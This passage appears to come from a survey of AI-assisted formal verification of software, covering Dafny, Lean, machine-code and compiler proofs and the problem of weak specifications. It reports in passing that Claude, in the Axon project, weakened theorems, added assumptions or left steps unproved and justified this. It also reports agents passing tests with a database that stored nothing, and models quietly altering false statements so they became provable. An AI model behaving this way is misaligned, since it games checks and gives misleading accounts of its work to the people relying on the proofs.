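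Solver timeouts were often a greater difficulty than the mathematics. Dafny usually gives its solver several proof obligations at once, and an obligation that passes by itself may time out when the solver has too many facts to process. This happened 36 times in the main routine of the Lengauer–Tarjan algorithm, which finds the nodes that every route to a given node must pass through. After the agent hid most definitions from the solver and revealed each one only inside the lemmas that needed it, the timeouts disappeared and the solver's work fell from about 2.1 billion units to 144 million. In seven other cases, the proof still failed after the agent had tried all such techniques, and the statement turned out to be false each time.

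At first, people suggested proof techniques and changes of strategy, but later they mostly monitored progress. For Edmonds' blossom algorithm, which pairs up as many connected nodes of a graph as possible, a person only chose the problem and watched, though the agent could draw on an earlier proof in Isabelle.

The programs and proofs total more than 74,000 lines of Dafny. Nineteen of the 37 algorithms went from pseudocode to a complete proof within about a day, while the slowest took 123 days, including long periods without progress. The models' training data probably included these well-known algorithms, so the results are weak evidence of how well the workflow would do on unfamiliar code. Wesselink and colleagues also did not compare the workflow with experts working alone.

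### Splitting a goal into lemmas

The agent's Dafny proofs contain more than 2,300 lemmas, and choosing good lemmas is also the main problem in Lean. In *Goedel-Code-Prover*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a fairly small model, with 8 billion weights, to choose lemmas. Their system is given a finished program and its specification, and only has to find the proof.

Language models are trained on many mathematical proofs from textbooks and online discussions, but on very little text that explains how to prove that a program meets its specification. Each program also defines its own functions, which no library has lemmas about. Li and colleagues argue that systems trained on mathematics therefore often propose lemmas that are false or no simpler than the original goal.

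One of their examples is a function that finds the only number that appears once in a list where all the others appear twice. A helper, `filterlist`, picks out all copies of a given number. The model can split the goal into two lemmas, one that `filterlist` returns a single element for the unique number and one that it returns two elements for each of the others.

A split must pass two tests. The model has to prove the original goal from the lemmas, and Lean checks that proof. Then a random tester tries up to 1,000 inputs on each lemma and rejects the split if any lemma fails. Without this second test, the model could propose a contradictory lemma, such as "this list is empty and has more than zero elements", from which any goal follows.

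The system then scores the split by how much simpler the lemmas are than the goal. It measures the difficulty d of a statement by counting the logical and program operators in it. For a goal G and lemmas L₁ to Lₖ, it combines the difficulties of the lemmas into one number,

d̄ = T · log(exp(d(L₁)/T) + … + exp(d(Lₖ)/T))

This is a smoothed version of the maximum, and the constant T sets how smooth it is. The score is

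S = max(1 − d̄ / d(G), 0)

if the split passes both tests, and 0 otherwise.

In the example, the goal has 18 operators and the lemmas have 7 and 8. With T = 1, d̄ is about 8.3 and S is about 0.54. If the lemmas had 17 and 3 operators, S would be about 0.06. The score depends mostly on the largest lemma, so the model gains little by splitting off an easy piece and leaving the hard part intact.

The search has two stages. In the first, the model repeatedly splits whichever open goal has the most operators, for up to 128 rounds or until there are 32 open lemmas. In the second, it tries to prove each remaining lemma and uses Lean's error messages to revise failed attempts, again for up to 128 rounds.

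Counting operators is crude, but it predicted quite well which programs the system would prove correct. The measure doesn't work for mathematics in general. When Li and colleagues applied it to ten theorems from Lean's mathematical library that people had already split into lemmas, every split scored zero. On one benchmark, using a second model to split the goals raised the share that an off-the-shelf model proved from about 20% to 54%.

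### Lean proofs about Rust programs

*Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) introduces EasyProver, a system that uses Anthropic's Fable 5 and needs no specially trained model or formula for scoring splits. An agent can start other agents, each with an empty context and its own copy of the project, which can start more. A child agent might use dozens of tool calls to prove a lemma and then return only the lemma, so its parent doesn't have to read the failed attempts. The parent reads the results and decides which approaches to continue. The hardest proofs used more than 300 agents.

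EasyProver freezes everything in the file up to the end of the theorem statement. It accepts a proof only after comparator, the strict checking tool described in Lean's manual, has approved it, regardless of whether the agent reports success.

Most benchmarks for Lean use programs written in Lean, but most software is in other languages. Ganguly and colleagues had a model solve programming problems in Rust, then used a tool called Aeneas to translate the solutions into Lean. They kept the 2,045 of 2,356 programs that passed their tests and gave the same outputs in both languages.

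The translation spells out many details that a mathematical version of the program leaves out. An addition can overflow and an array access can go out of bounds, so the translated operations return either a value or a failure, and the proof must show that the failure can't happen. Each Rust loop becomes a function that passes its changing variables from one step to the next. An assignment to one element of an array becomes a function that builds a new array.

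These details make the proofs much harder. EasyProver had solved nearly all the problems in several existing benchmarks, but with 30 minutes per statement it proved only 1,054 of 2,000 sampled statements about the translated programs. It proved 84% of the statements about edge cases and 31% of those that gave an explicit contract. The programs were simpler than most production code. Each was a single function, and the researchers excluded hash tables and most programs that keep state between calls.

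### Checker verdicts as a training reward

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. A proof checker can provide the scores with little computation and no human judgement. Tests can too, but a model may learn to exploit them, as when Jitskit's agents passed their tests with a database that stored no data. This kind of exploit doesn't work against a proof checker, as long as the model can't change the specification.

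The trouble with a verdict of "accepted" or "rejected" is that it carries little information. Li and colleagues used a method called *group relative policy optimisation*, in which the model makes several attempts at the same problem (eight in their case) and learns from the differences between them. An attempt with reward r receives the value

(r − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

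and training makes attempts with positive values more likely. If all eight proofs fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing.

They therefore trained the two skills differently. They rewarded the model for splitting goals using the score S, which can take any value from 0 to 1 and so can distinguish a good split from a mediocre one. They trained it to write proofs without a reward, by having it imitate proofs that Lean had accepted. The model tried each lemma first, and a larger model tried the ones it failed to prove. Lemmas from successful splits became new training problems, which gave the model a growing supply of easier tasks.

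Before reinforcement learning, the model learned from 281,000 splits and 151,000 proofs written by GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, all of which had passed the checks. Reinforcement learning raised its success rate on one benchmark by only one to three percentage points, in a single training run. In this system, the checker was much more useful for selecting examples to imitate than for providing rewards.

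Ganguly and colleagues propose a scheme that would also reward disproofs. One agent writes a statement about a program, intending it to be true or false. A second agent earns a reward if it proves the statement or its negation. The first earns a reward if the outcome matches its intention, and neither learns from a statement that stays unresolved. Using separate agents prevents the prover from choosing easy statements for itself. The first agent could still aim for trivial statements, so the pipeline filters those out. Ganguly and colleagues have not yet trained a model this way.

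### Checking a limited number of passes

Another approach is to ask for less than a full proof. In *VIVERRA*, Wu, Klopfenstein and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.1 write C programs with *assertions*, which are conditions that should hold at particular points in the code. They then checked the programs with *bounded model checkers*, which write out the passes of a loop one by one up to a limit and use a solver to search for an input that makes an assertion fail. This method needs no loop invariant. With a limit of five passes, the tool could check `Largest` on every list of up to six numbers, but not on every list of seven.

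Many of the C programs accept larger inputs, such as arrays of up to 100 numbers. Viverra therefore has the model make a reduced copy in which no loop runs more than five times. The guarantee applies only to this copy, so an assertion can hold there and still fail in the program the user receives.

If the checkers can't verify an assertion on its own, they try again, assuming that all the earlier ones hold. Viverra labels the result as conditional if it depends on an assertion that remains unverified. It then translates the verified assertions into English and adds the translations to the program as comments.

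Across 17 tasks, the model wrote 514 assertions. The checkers verified 474 of them outright and 5 more under assumptions. Some of these are uninformative. In a sorting program, one assertion states that the array ends up sorted, but another only compares two variables right after the program sets one equal to the other.

Wu and colleagues tested whether the comments help people understand code. They wrote ten multiple-choice questions and gave crowdworkers a program with or without the comments. At least 20 people answered each question in each version, for a total of 400 completed tasks. The comments improved accuracy on eight of the ten questions and made no difference on the other two. On a question about the order in which a program prints its output, accuracy rose from 40% to 100%.

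However, each question was about a fact stated in one of the comments. The study shows that people can find and use a correct hint, but not that they would notice a bug that no comment mentions. Wu and colleagues warn that a few verified facts may lead users to believe the whole program is correct.

### Equivalent programs that are not equally easy to verify

Two programs can do the same job and differ greatly in how hard they are to verify. Yu and Martins measured this with Why3, an automated verifier that can call several solvers. For each of 73 programming tasks, a model wrote four programs, one for each combination of loop or recursion with arrays or linked lists. The model had to finalize the contracts before it wrote the programs, and all 292 programs passed their tests before the proof attempts began.

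Why3 verified 96 programs at the first attempt and 154 after two rounds of repair. The 154 included 84 of the 146 recursive programs and 70 of the 146 programs with loops. Recursive programs probably did better because many of the specifications were themselves recursive, so a recursive program matches them step by step, as in the Lean version of the largest-number proof. For a loop, the model has to come up with an invariant. Results for arrays and lists were about the same.

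For 49 of the 73 tasks, at least one of the four programs passed. In 25 of those 49, at least one other program failed, so a model that wrote only one program might well have failed the task. The best single style, recursion over arrays, succeeded on 44 tasks. The gain from 44 to 49 is modest, and some of it may come from having four attempts.

Recursion isn't always the better choice. Viverra instructs its model to avoid recursion because bounded model checkers work by unrolling loops. Feng and colleagues got complete proofs for 28 of 50 problems with loops in Velvet, and for 17 when the same model wrote ordinary Lean programs on the same budget. They chose problems that suit loops, and Velvet also proves many conditions automatically, so their experiment doesn't isolate the effect of programming style.

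A model should write its code with a particular verifier in mind. When a proof stalls, the model may do better to rewrite the program than to keep repairing the proof, as long as the contract stays fixed. But the easiest version to verify may be slow, and an ordinary contract specifies only the result. Feng and colleagues also gave each of their problems a target running time.

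## What has been proved about real software

Researchers have also used language models to prove facts about software already in use, most of it written without verification in mind. The largest such effort by length of proof is the October 2026 study by Theorem and Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, a group that studies security risks from AI. Jason Gross and Rajashree Agrawal, who had worked together on proofs about small transformers, co-wrote Anthropic's report on the study. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (Smith, 2026) gives the length of the proofs in its title.

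### From a fuzz test to a theorem

All 123 libraries take part in OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that continuously tests open-source software by *fuzzing*. A fuzzer runs a program on very many semi-random inputs to see whether any of them makes it fail. To fuzz a library, a programmer writes a short function, the *entry point*, that takes a block of bytes and hands it to the library. For a C version of `Largest`, the entry point might look like this:

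```
int LLVMFuzzerTestOneInput(const uint8_t *data, size_t size) {
  if (size == 0) return 0;
  uint8_t m = largest(data, size);
  for (size_t k = 0; k < size; k++)
    assert(data[k] <= m);
  return 0;
}
```

The fuzzer chooses some bytes, calls the function, and repeats this millions of times. `assert` stops the program with an error if its condition is false. The fuzzer saves any input that leads to a failed assertion, a crash or an illegal memory access.

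The same function can serve as a specification. Each run of the fuzzer shows whether the program ends normally for one choice of bytes. Putting a letter in place of the chosen bytes gives a theorem:

For every sequence of bytes d shorter than 64 MB, the program exits normally when given d.

Anthropic and Theorem proved a statement of this kind for 239 entry points, about two per library, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). Exiting normally means exiting without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion. Memory-safety errors are listed separately because they don't always cause a crash. A program that reads just past the end of a buffer often reads other memory it owns and carries on with the wrong data. Even with the 64 MB limit, the number of possible inputs has over 150 million digits.

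This method avoids one of the main obstacles to verifying everyday code, the lack of a written specification. It automatically converted existing fuzz tests into formal specifications, according to the Russian news site OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026).

The resulting specifications are weak, though. The entry point above checks that no element exceeds m but doesn't check that m is in the list, so a version of `largest` that always returned 255 would satisfy the theorem. If a fuzz test contains no assertions, the theorem covers only crashes and memory errors, so an XML parser that rejected every document would satisfy it. The theorem also doesn't cover library code that the entry point never calls.

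### Why the proofs are about machine code

A compiler turns C source code into machine instructions, and the processor runs only the instructions. Claude's proofs are about these instructions. Anthropic and Theorem compiled the libraries for RISC-V, a family of processors with a small, openly published instruction set.

A proof about the machine code doesn't require trusting the compiler. Suppose a C program guards against overflow with the line `if (len + 10 < len) return ERROR;`, where `len` is a signed integer. The C standard doesn't define what happens when a signed integer overflows, so a compiler may assume that it never does, conclude that the condition is always false, and delete the check. The check still appears in the source, but a proof about the machine code can't rely on it.

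The security company Zellic also verifies machine code. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) gives two more reasons for doing so. A model of the processor is simpler than a model of a programming language, so people have less to trust. Verifying machine code also works for programs from any language or compiler, and for machine code written by hand. However, the proofs are longer.

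A small example shows where the length comes from. The loop in `largest` might compile to these six RISC-V instructions:

```
loop: beq  a1, a2, done    # stop at the end of the array
      lbu  t0, 0(a1)       # load the next byte
      bgeu a0, t0, skip    # is the old maximum at least as large?
      mv   a0, t0          # if not, replace it
skip: addi a1, a1, 1       # move to the next address
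      j    loop
done:
```

Register a0 holds the largest byte so far, a1 holds the address of the next byte, and a2 holds the address just after the last one. Only the `lbu` instruction accesses memory. To prove that it never reads outside the array, we use the invariant that a1 is at least the array's starting address and at most a2. When the program reaches `lbu`, it has just checked that a1 and a2 differ, so a1 is less than a2 and the byte is inside the array. Adding one to a1 then leaves it at most a2, so the invariant still holds.

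This argument doesn't involve the largest number. Proving that a program doesn't crash often doesn't require reasoning about what it computes, which makes it easier than proving that its results are right.

The full proof also has to cover details that aren't visible in the source code. Addresses are 64-bit numbers that wrap around to zero, so the proof must show that the array doesn't run past the highest address. It must also show that no earlier instruction has overwritten the address the function returns to. OpenNET reports about 600,000 lines of Rocq for a binary of 18,000 instructions, or 33 lines per instruction. At that rate, the six instructions above would take about 200 lines.

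### The bugs, and two stronger theorems

A no-crash theorem is false if any input within the limit makes the program crash, so attempts to prove one can reveal bugs. OpenNET reports that Claude found hundreds of errors that fuzzing had missed, and wrote fixes for them. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used XML parser. The total also includes logic errors, so it is not a count of security holes.

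The comparison with fuzzing is fairly direct because both methods used the same entry points. It does not show how many of these bugs Claude would have found by reading the code for mistakes without trying to prove anything.

In one case, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib, a common compression format, conforms to RFC 1950, which defines the format. This is a much stronger result than proving that the code doesn't crash. RFC 1950 is a better specification than most programs have, because programmers wrote it so that different implementations could read each other's files.

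lean-zip, compression software written in Lean, has a proof that decompressing a compressed file returns the original. The same guarantee would hold for a program that left every file unchanged, so tests or further theorems have to establish that the output is smaller and that other programs can read it. Users also rely on Lean's compiler and runtime. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a buffer overflow that fuzzing exposed in the runtime.

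Anthropic and Theorem's other large example was new software, an interpreter that Claude wrote in Rust for a subset of Python. Claude used Verus to prove that the interpreter follows the semantics of CPython, the program that most people use to run Python. The proof depends on a formal description of those semantics, which could be wrong, so the researchers ran more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs in both interpreters. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases and differed for roughly 850 programs, which were known edge cases according to OpenNET.

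### Copying CPython into Lean

Testing was necessary because Python has no precise written definition. In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) point out that the reference manual covers normal use but gives little detail on odd cases, so in practice Python is whatever CPython does. They had Claude Opus 5.5 copy CPython's C functions into Lean line by line and then prove theorems about the copies.

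One of these functions calculates how many numbers a Python range contains. For a positive step and a start below the end, the answer is

1 + ⌊(end − 1 − start) / step⌋

The range from 2 up to but not including 10, in steps of 3, contains 2, 5 and 8, and the formula gives 1 + ⌊7/3⌋ = 3. The Lean copy has to reproduce C's arithmetic, in which unsigned numbers wrap around to 0 at 2⁶⁴. If the copy used ordinary whole numbers, the theorem might hold for it but not for the original. Every proof about this function also assumes that the step isn't zero.

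Before anyone tries to prove anything about a copy, the researchers compare it with real Python on tens of thousands of inputs. An agent that didn't write the copy must then accept it. By November 2026, agents had written 613,318 lines of Lean, and 4,071 functions, or 16% of CPython, had passed this review.

The proofs are about the copies, so they give strong evidence about the real functions but no guarantee. If a copy differs from the original on an input that the tests missed, its theorem may not hold for the original on that input. The machine-code approach also depends on a hand-made model, but one model of the processor works for every program, while this project needs a new copy for each function.

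Andrews and Zhang collected 418 bug reports from the work, most of them for minor problems. About 55 describe ways that ordinary Python code can crash the interpreter or corrupt memory.

### What the library proofs assume

Anthropic and Theorem's theorems hold for a model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. OpenNET lists three risks that remain outside the formal model.

Threads running at once can interfere with each other, for example when one frees memory that another is still using. The model used in the proof has only one thread, so it can't represent such errors. A program proved safe in this model could still fail when a web server calls it from many threads.

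The proofs are about static binaries, in which the compiler's tools have already copied all the library code into one file. This fixes exactly which instructions will run. With dynamic linking, a program loads shared libraries when it starts, so on most computers an update to a shared library can change the instructions a program uses without changing the program itself.

Finally, real hardware can have faults, such as a design flaw in the processor or a flipped bit in memory. The theorem also depends on Linux behaving as the model describes when a program requests memory or reads a file.

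The choice of RISC-V is probably the most important limitation for users. Leip quotes Anthropic acknowledging that most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors and link them dynamically to glibc, the usual C library on Linux. The verified binaries instead contain musl, a smaller C library. A user on an ordinary laptop benefits from the bug fixes, which apply to the source code, but runs a binary that the theorems don't cover.

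### An x86 program from start to finish

Zellic and its partner V12 set out to prove theorems about the binaries that people normally use. Most desktop computers and servers have x86 processors, whose instruction set is much more complicated than RISC-V. The project began in mid-September 2026, and its first results came out at the end of October.

Glibc also makes even a trivial program complicated. The C library runs setup code before a C program reaches `main`, the function where the programmer's own code begins. Leip estimates that glibc on x86 executes about ten times as many distinct instructions before `main` as musl does on RISC-V. The setup code calls `strcmp`, a function that compares two pieces of text. The musl version compiles to 14 instructions on RISC-V, four of which are branches. Glibc includes several versions and picks one to suit the processor. The version that Zellic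 had to verify has 316 instructions, including 45 jumps, and can return from 12 places.

The published proof covers one program from when Linux starts it until it exits, including glibc setup, memory allocation, input and output. It shows that every run that reaches `main` ends in a specified way. It does not rule out that a run could crash or get stuck during setup, but it limits what the program can do in that case, such as what it can print.

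The theorem assumes that the program runs on the same processor model as the developers' virtual machine, because the model determines which version of `strcmp` is used. It also assumes that requests to Linux for memory always succeed, that nothing outside the process interferes with it, and that the user hasn't changed glibc's settings. Like Anthropic's proofs, it covers only statically linked, single-threaded programs.

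Leip believes this is the first published proof to cover a whole run of such a program. It covers only one program, compared with Anthropic's 239 entry points. It shows that proofs about x86 and glibc are possible, but gives little indication of the effort a large library would take.

### Proofs about source code

Other projects prove theorems about source code, which requires them to trust more software. *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (Shlyakhtun, Gryzlov and colleagues, 2026) verifies parts of liblzma, a C compression library. Agents wrote the proofs in Rocq, with 1,595 sessions on the main decoding function, while people controlled the specifications.

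The proofs establish memory safety and *partial* correctness, which means that if a function returns, its result matches the researchers' model of the decoder. The proofs don't rule out that the function never returns. The theorems also assume that callers respect each function's preconditions and that some of the functions it calls meet their contracts. The work exposed undefined behaviour when one decoder receives no input, a case in which the C standard allows the compiled program to do anything.

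In 2024, an attacker inserted a backdoor into liblzma through its build process, the steps that turn source code into a binary. A proof about the C code of the library's decoder would not have revealed the backdoor, but a proof about the binary that users received would have had to account for the added instructions.

Cryptographic algorithms suit source-level proofs because official standards define exactly what they must compute. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes how researchers turn the standard into a formal specification in Lean, use Aeneas to translate Rust code from the company's cryptography library into Lean, and prove that the code matches the specification. AI agents help write the proofs. The algorithms include SHA-3, which computes short fingerprints of data, and ML-KEM, which lets two parties agree on a secret key and should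 resist attacks by quantum computers.

These theorems show that the code computes what the standard requires, but they don't show that the standard is secure. A messaging system also has to combine such algorithms correctly, and a mistake in combining them can expose messages even if every part works.

### Signal's encryption

The messaging app Signal encrypts messages so that only the sender and recipient can read them. Its code library, libsignal, is the reference implementation of Signal's encryption protocol. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, proved security properties of libsignal's machine code for ARM processors, the kind found in most phones. Google DeepMind announced the proofs in November 2026.

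A person guided one agent in writing the specifications in Lean. Other agents then searched for proofs without supervision, and the system accepted a proof only if Lean's kernel checked it against the approved specification.

The proofs cover the handshake in which two devices agree on a secret key, and the *ratchet* that keeps changing the keys as the conversation goes on. They establish four properties:

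- Handshake secrecy: an eavesdropper can't learn the key that the two devices agree on.
- Authentication: an attacker can't pose as one of the two parties.
- Forward secrecy: an attacker who steals the current keys can't use them to read earlier messages.
- Post-compromise security: after such a theft, the conversation can become secure again once the devices have exchanged new keys.

These properties must hold whatever an attacker does, so the specification also needs a model of the attacker. Chaudhuri and colleagues use the two standard kinds. In a *symbolic* model, encrypted data can be read only with the right key, and the proof shows that no sequence of permitted moves gives the attacker the secret. In a *computational* model, the attacker is any program with limited computing time, and the proof shows that its chance of success is very small if certain mathematical problems are hard.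 Computational models are more realistic, but their proofs are usually more difficult.

Earlier researchers had proved on paper that protocols like Signal's are secure. According to Chaudhuri and colleagues, these are the first proofs to connect such guarantees to the unmodified code of a widely used implementation. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean. *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026), the announcement on the company's website, instead gives the figure as over three million. The proofs rest on about 26,000 lines of trusted specifications and processor semantics, enough to fill about 500 pages, and an error in those lines could make the theorems misleading.

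The verified binary is a small program built around the parts of libsignal that handle one-to-one sessions and messages, not the Signal app itself, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026). *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* reports that the proofs leave out group chats, the Android and iOS apps, and key generation. They also leave out side channels, which are leaks through things like the time a calculation takes.

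Key generation is an important omission because every other guarantee depends on it. If a phone's random number generator is predictable, an attacker can guess the keys without breaking the protocol.

The work found no new flaws in the code it covered, so its main product was assurance. The lack of new flaws is less surprising than it would be for an ordinary library, because many specialists had already studied libsignal. The Beneficial AI Foundation funds a separate programme with similar aims, Signal Shot, to produce a proof in Lean of Signal's messaging software. Runtime Verification's *From Rust Source Code to Mathematical Proof* describes that company's plan to take part.

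### A compiler that an agent wrote and proved

Verifying machine code is one way to avoid trusting a compiler. Another is to verify the compiler, as the developers of CompCert did by hand. *Testing, Credible Compilation, and Verification in the Axon Verified Compiler in Lean* (Rinard, 2026) describes how Claude Code wrote a new compiler, Axon, and its proofs under the supervision of Rinard, an MIT computer scientist. The project took 34 days.

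Axon translates a small language, inspired by Fortran, into instructions for ARM processors. The language has loops, conditionals and one-dimensional arrays, but no user-defined procedures. It is much easier to compile than C.

Three kinds of theorem describe the compiler. The first guarantees that a compiled program can only finish, stop with an error after dividing by zero or going outside an array, or run forever. The second guarantees that the original program could do whatever the compiled program does, with the same final values for its variables. Both would hold for a compiler that rejected every program, so the third guarantees that the compiler produces output for every well-formed program.

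The agent proved the basic translation correct once and for all, but not the optimisations, which rewrite a program to run faster. Programmers change optimisations often, so proofs about them would need frequent repair. Instead, each time Axon's optimisation code runs, it must produce a *certificate*, a set of claims about why the new program is equivalent to the old one. A verified checker examines the certificate, and the compiler discards the optimisation if the check fails.

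One optimisation moved constant assignments out of loops so that they would run only once. An early version assumed that a variable assigned a constant inside a loop keeps that value throughout, which is false if the loop assigns it 1 and later 2. The checker rejected the certificate for such a loop, but still accepted the optimisation for loops where the assumption was true. The bug could therefore leave a program slower than necessary, but could not make it incorrect.

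The checker has about 1,000 lines of code and 4,500 lines of proof, while the optimisations have about 1,350 lines and need no proof. Claude proposed a better way to assign variables to registers and implemented it within minutes, and Rinard never read the new code. Some programs then ran up to 1.85 times as fast.

Proof attempts exposed bugs that occur in rare cases. For example, the compiler produced no instructions for copying a decimal number from memory to a register in one situation. Testing found that Axon sometimes stored values in a register called x18, which macOS reserves for itself. The proofs could easily have missed this bug because the formal model describes the processor, which allows any program to use x18.

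Another mismatch remains in the finished compiler. Some ARM instructions multiply two numbers and add a third, rounding only once, at the end. Axon's model rounds after the multiplication and again after the addition, so a real program's result can differ slightly from the one in the theorem.

Rinard read none of the verified code, but the theorems depend on about 700 unproved lines that define the source language and the processor. The programs that read the source text and write out the assembly code add about 1,230 more unproved lines. Rinard only scanned these parts and judged them "broadly plausibly correct". This is a weak check on the files that determine what the proofs mean, especially since the same agent wrote them.

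Like the agent in Spiwack's project, Claude tried to avoid the hardest proofs. It sometimes weakened a theorem's conclusion, added an assumption or left a step unproved, and gave reasons why this was acceptable.

### The cost of checking

Axon has about four lines of proof for each line of code. Gross has put the usual ratio between 10 and 100, and seL4's is 23. The proofs about RISC-V binaries have 33 lines per instruction, and a line of C often compiles to several instructions. Line counts in different languages aren't strictly comparable, but proofs about machine code are much longer than the programs they cover.

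Length matters less when a model writes the proof and nobody reads it. A computer still has to check it, however, and Gross warns that checkers can slow down faster than the code grows. A simple model shows how. Suppose a proof follows a program one instruction at a time and keeps a description of memory that gains one entry at each step. If the checker goes through the whole description every time, the work for n instructions is

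1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1) / 2

For 18,000 instructions, this comes to about 162 million units of work. Doubling the length of the program roughly quadruples the work.

Dividing the program into 100 functions of 180 instructions each cuts the total to a hundredth of the original amount. The same formula gives about 16,000 units per function, or 1.6 million in all. A computer can also check the functions in parallel. But each function needs its own specification, strong enough to verify the functions that call it, and a person or a model has to write all of these.

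In November 2026, Andrew Sutherland of MIT checked the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. The proof is very large, but it divides into modules. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, records that all 175,187 modules compiled without errors. An independent kernel written in Rust then checked the full proof in under 28 minutes. The comparator check, which confirms that the theorem statements are the intended ones, was still running when Sutherland last updated the page that day. Results may differ for proofs about software, because they often involve long calculations on the state of a machine.

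Finding a proof usually takes far longer than checking it. In the Axon project, Claude spent most of its time searching for proofs, while writing code, running tests and fixing certificates took almost no time by comparison. Each new language feature also meant updating proofs that had already passed. New features were therefore usually ready well before their proofs, and the compiler was unverified for most of its development.

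## What a checked proof can leave unproved

A program can pass every check described so far and still be wrong. The specification may be too weak, the formal model may differ from the real program or machine, or a bug may lead the checker to accept an invalid proof. All three have happened in work that language models produced or helped to produce. Weak specifications are the hardest to rule out because the user's intent exists only in prose or in the user's head, so no checker can compare it with the theorem.

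### A useless program with a valid proof

The specification of `Largest` has two postconditions: m is in the list, and no element exceeds m. If the upper bound is missing, this program passes:

```
method Largest(xs: seq<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires |xs| > 0
  ensures m in xs
{
  m := xs[0];
}
```

A specification is *vacuous* if it is so weak that a useless program can satisfy it. Suppose a program is meant to return the largest number in a non-empty list, but the specification requires only that the result be in the list. A program that always returns the first element has a valid proof against this specification, yet for the list 3, 9, 4 it returns 3 instead of 9.

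A faulty precondition can be even worse. If `Largest` required a list with more than zero and fewer than zero elements, no list would qualify, so every program would meet the specification.

That contradiction is obvious, but others are harder to see. Tolmach and Klaus cite an example from FaithformBench, a benchmark for translating mathematics into Lean. A model was given the deliberately wrong step that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The right answer is 45, because 3ˣ⁺² is nine times 3ˣ. The model declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the theorem's assumption is impossible and its false conclusion can be proved. Every specially trained model tested on the benchmark made silent corrections of this kind, and the models that were best at translating correct statements made them most often.

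### Verified programs with no postconditions

In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) measured how often a verifier accepts programs that lack a useful specification. They reproduced a system from Li, Zetzsche and Somayyajula (2025) in which a language model writes a program in Dafny and a compiler translates it into Python. They had Claude Opus 4.7 write ten programs for each of the 164 short tasks in the HumanEval benchmark.

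Dafny accepted 1,625 of the 1,640 programs (99.1%), but only 5.3% of the accepted programs had a postcondition. On two harder benchmarks, that share was about 10% and 11%. Without a postcondition, Dafny still proves that a program stops and never reads outside an array, but it proves nothing about the result.

The prompt probably explains much of this. Its example program has no postcondition but includes some test cases. Dafny assumes these tests will pass and leaves them to be run later. The model produced programs with the same structure. Vempaty and colleagues therefore blame reporting acceptance rates alone, not the system they reproduced.

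They also report a lower figure, 1.9%, for programs with a postcondition that refers to a definition in a separate specification file. This figure is a weaker measure of quality. The full version of `Largest` would not be counted, because it spells out its postconditions and refers to no other file, yet its specification allows only the right answer.

In a second experiment, Vempaty and colleagues used their own system, which produces Rust programs and rejects any component whose postconditions don't refer to the specification file. On one benchmark, 124 of 1,080 fully verified programs (11.5%) failed hidden tests. On another, 229 of 1,545 (14.8%) did. Weak specifications could explain these failures, but so could errors in the translation from Dafny to Rust or in the tests.

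Vempaty and colleagues tested specifications more directly, using the 1,316 programs for the second benchmark that were verified and also passed the hidden tests. They turned each postcondition into a small program and ran it to see whether it accepted right answers and rejected wrong ones. They also compared the preconditions with the intended ones. Only 535 of the programs (41%) passed every check. This suggests that a correct program with a valid proof often has a specification that doesn't match the task.

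### Testing and reading the specification

Running a postcondition on wrong answers is a quick test, and LeetProof does something similar before it writes any code. Trying the wrong answer 3 for the list 3, 9, 4 immediately shows that the upper bound is missing. But the test only covers answers that a person or search program has tried.

A stronger test is to prove that the specification allows only one answer for each input. The full specification of `Largest` passes, as the argument with m and m′ showed. Without the upper bound, the proof fails, because both 3 and 9 satisfy the specification for the list above. The test detects any missing clause whose absence allows a second answer. It can't detect a specification that allows only one answer but describes the wrong function, such as one for the smallest number. It also doesn't suit tasks with several right answers, such as finding the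 position of the largest number when there is a tie.

A second language model can also compare the specification with the request, but models are not yet reliable at this. Tolmach and Klaus cite a study in which model judges missed a quarter of the faulty Verus specifications.

The user may not be able to read a specification written in Dafny or Lean. The research system Astrogator tries to solve this problem for Ansible, a language for configuring servers. It expresses the user's request in a formal query language that resembles English, so the user can confirm that the query is right. It then works out what the model's Ansible program would do, using symbols in place of particular values, and checks the result against the query. A knowledge base supplies details that vary between systems, so the query can stay short.

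On 21 tasks, Astrogator verified 83% of correct programs and identified 92% of incorrect ones. These figures don't measure how well users notice a query that misstates what they want. The knowledge base must also be trusted, since an error in it could let a wrong program through. The approach probably works best in a narrow field like server configuration, where people ask for a limited range of things.

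### When the formal model differs from the program

A proof can establish the right property of the wrong program. This risk is greatest when a language model reads some code, writes its own formal description of it, and proves theorems about the description. If the description leaves out an error case, the proofs will still succeed.

Tolmach and Klaus describe an example from SysMoBench, a benchmark for formal models of real systems. Claude had to describe how etcd, a database that runs on several servers, implements Raft, a published method for keeping such servers in agreement. It essentially reproduced the description in the appendix of the original Raft paper. Its description passed every check but had little to do with etcd's code.

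The other example is ZooKeeper, which also coordinates groups of servers. When a server changes its vote for a leader, the real code overwrites the old vote. The formal model instead added the new vote to a set and kept the old one. A theorem about which server can win might therefore hold for the formal model but not for ZooKeeper. Formal models written by leading language models scored nearly 100% for syntax but only about 46% for agreement with the real code.

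The best remedy is to translate the code mechanically, as Aeneas does for Rust. A mechanical translator can have bugs too, but fixing a rule corrects every translation that uses it. When a language model translates the code, people can only correct one translation at a time.

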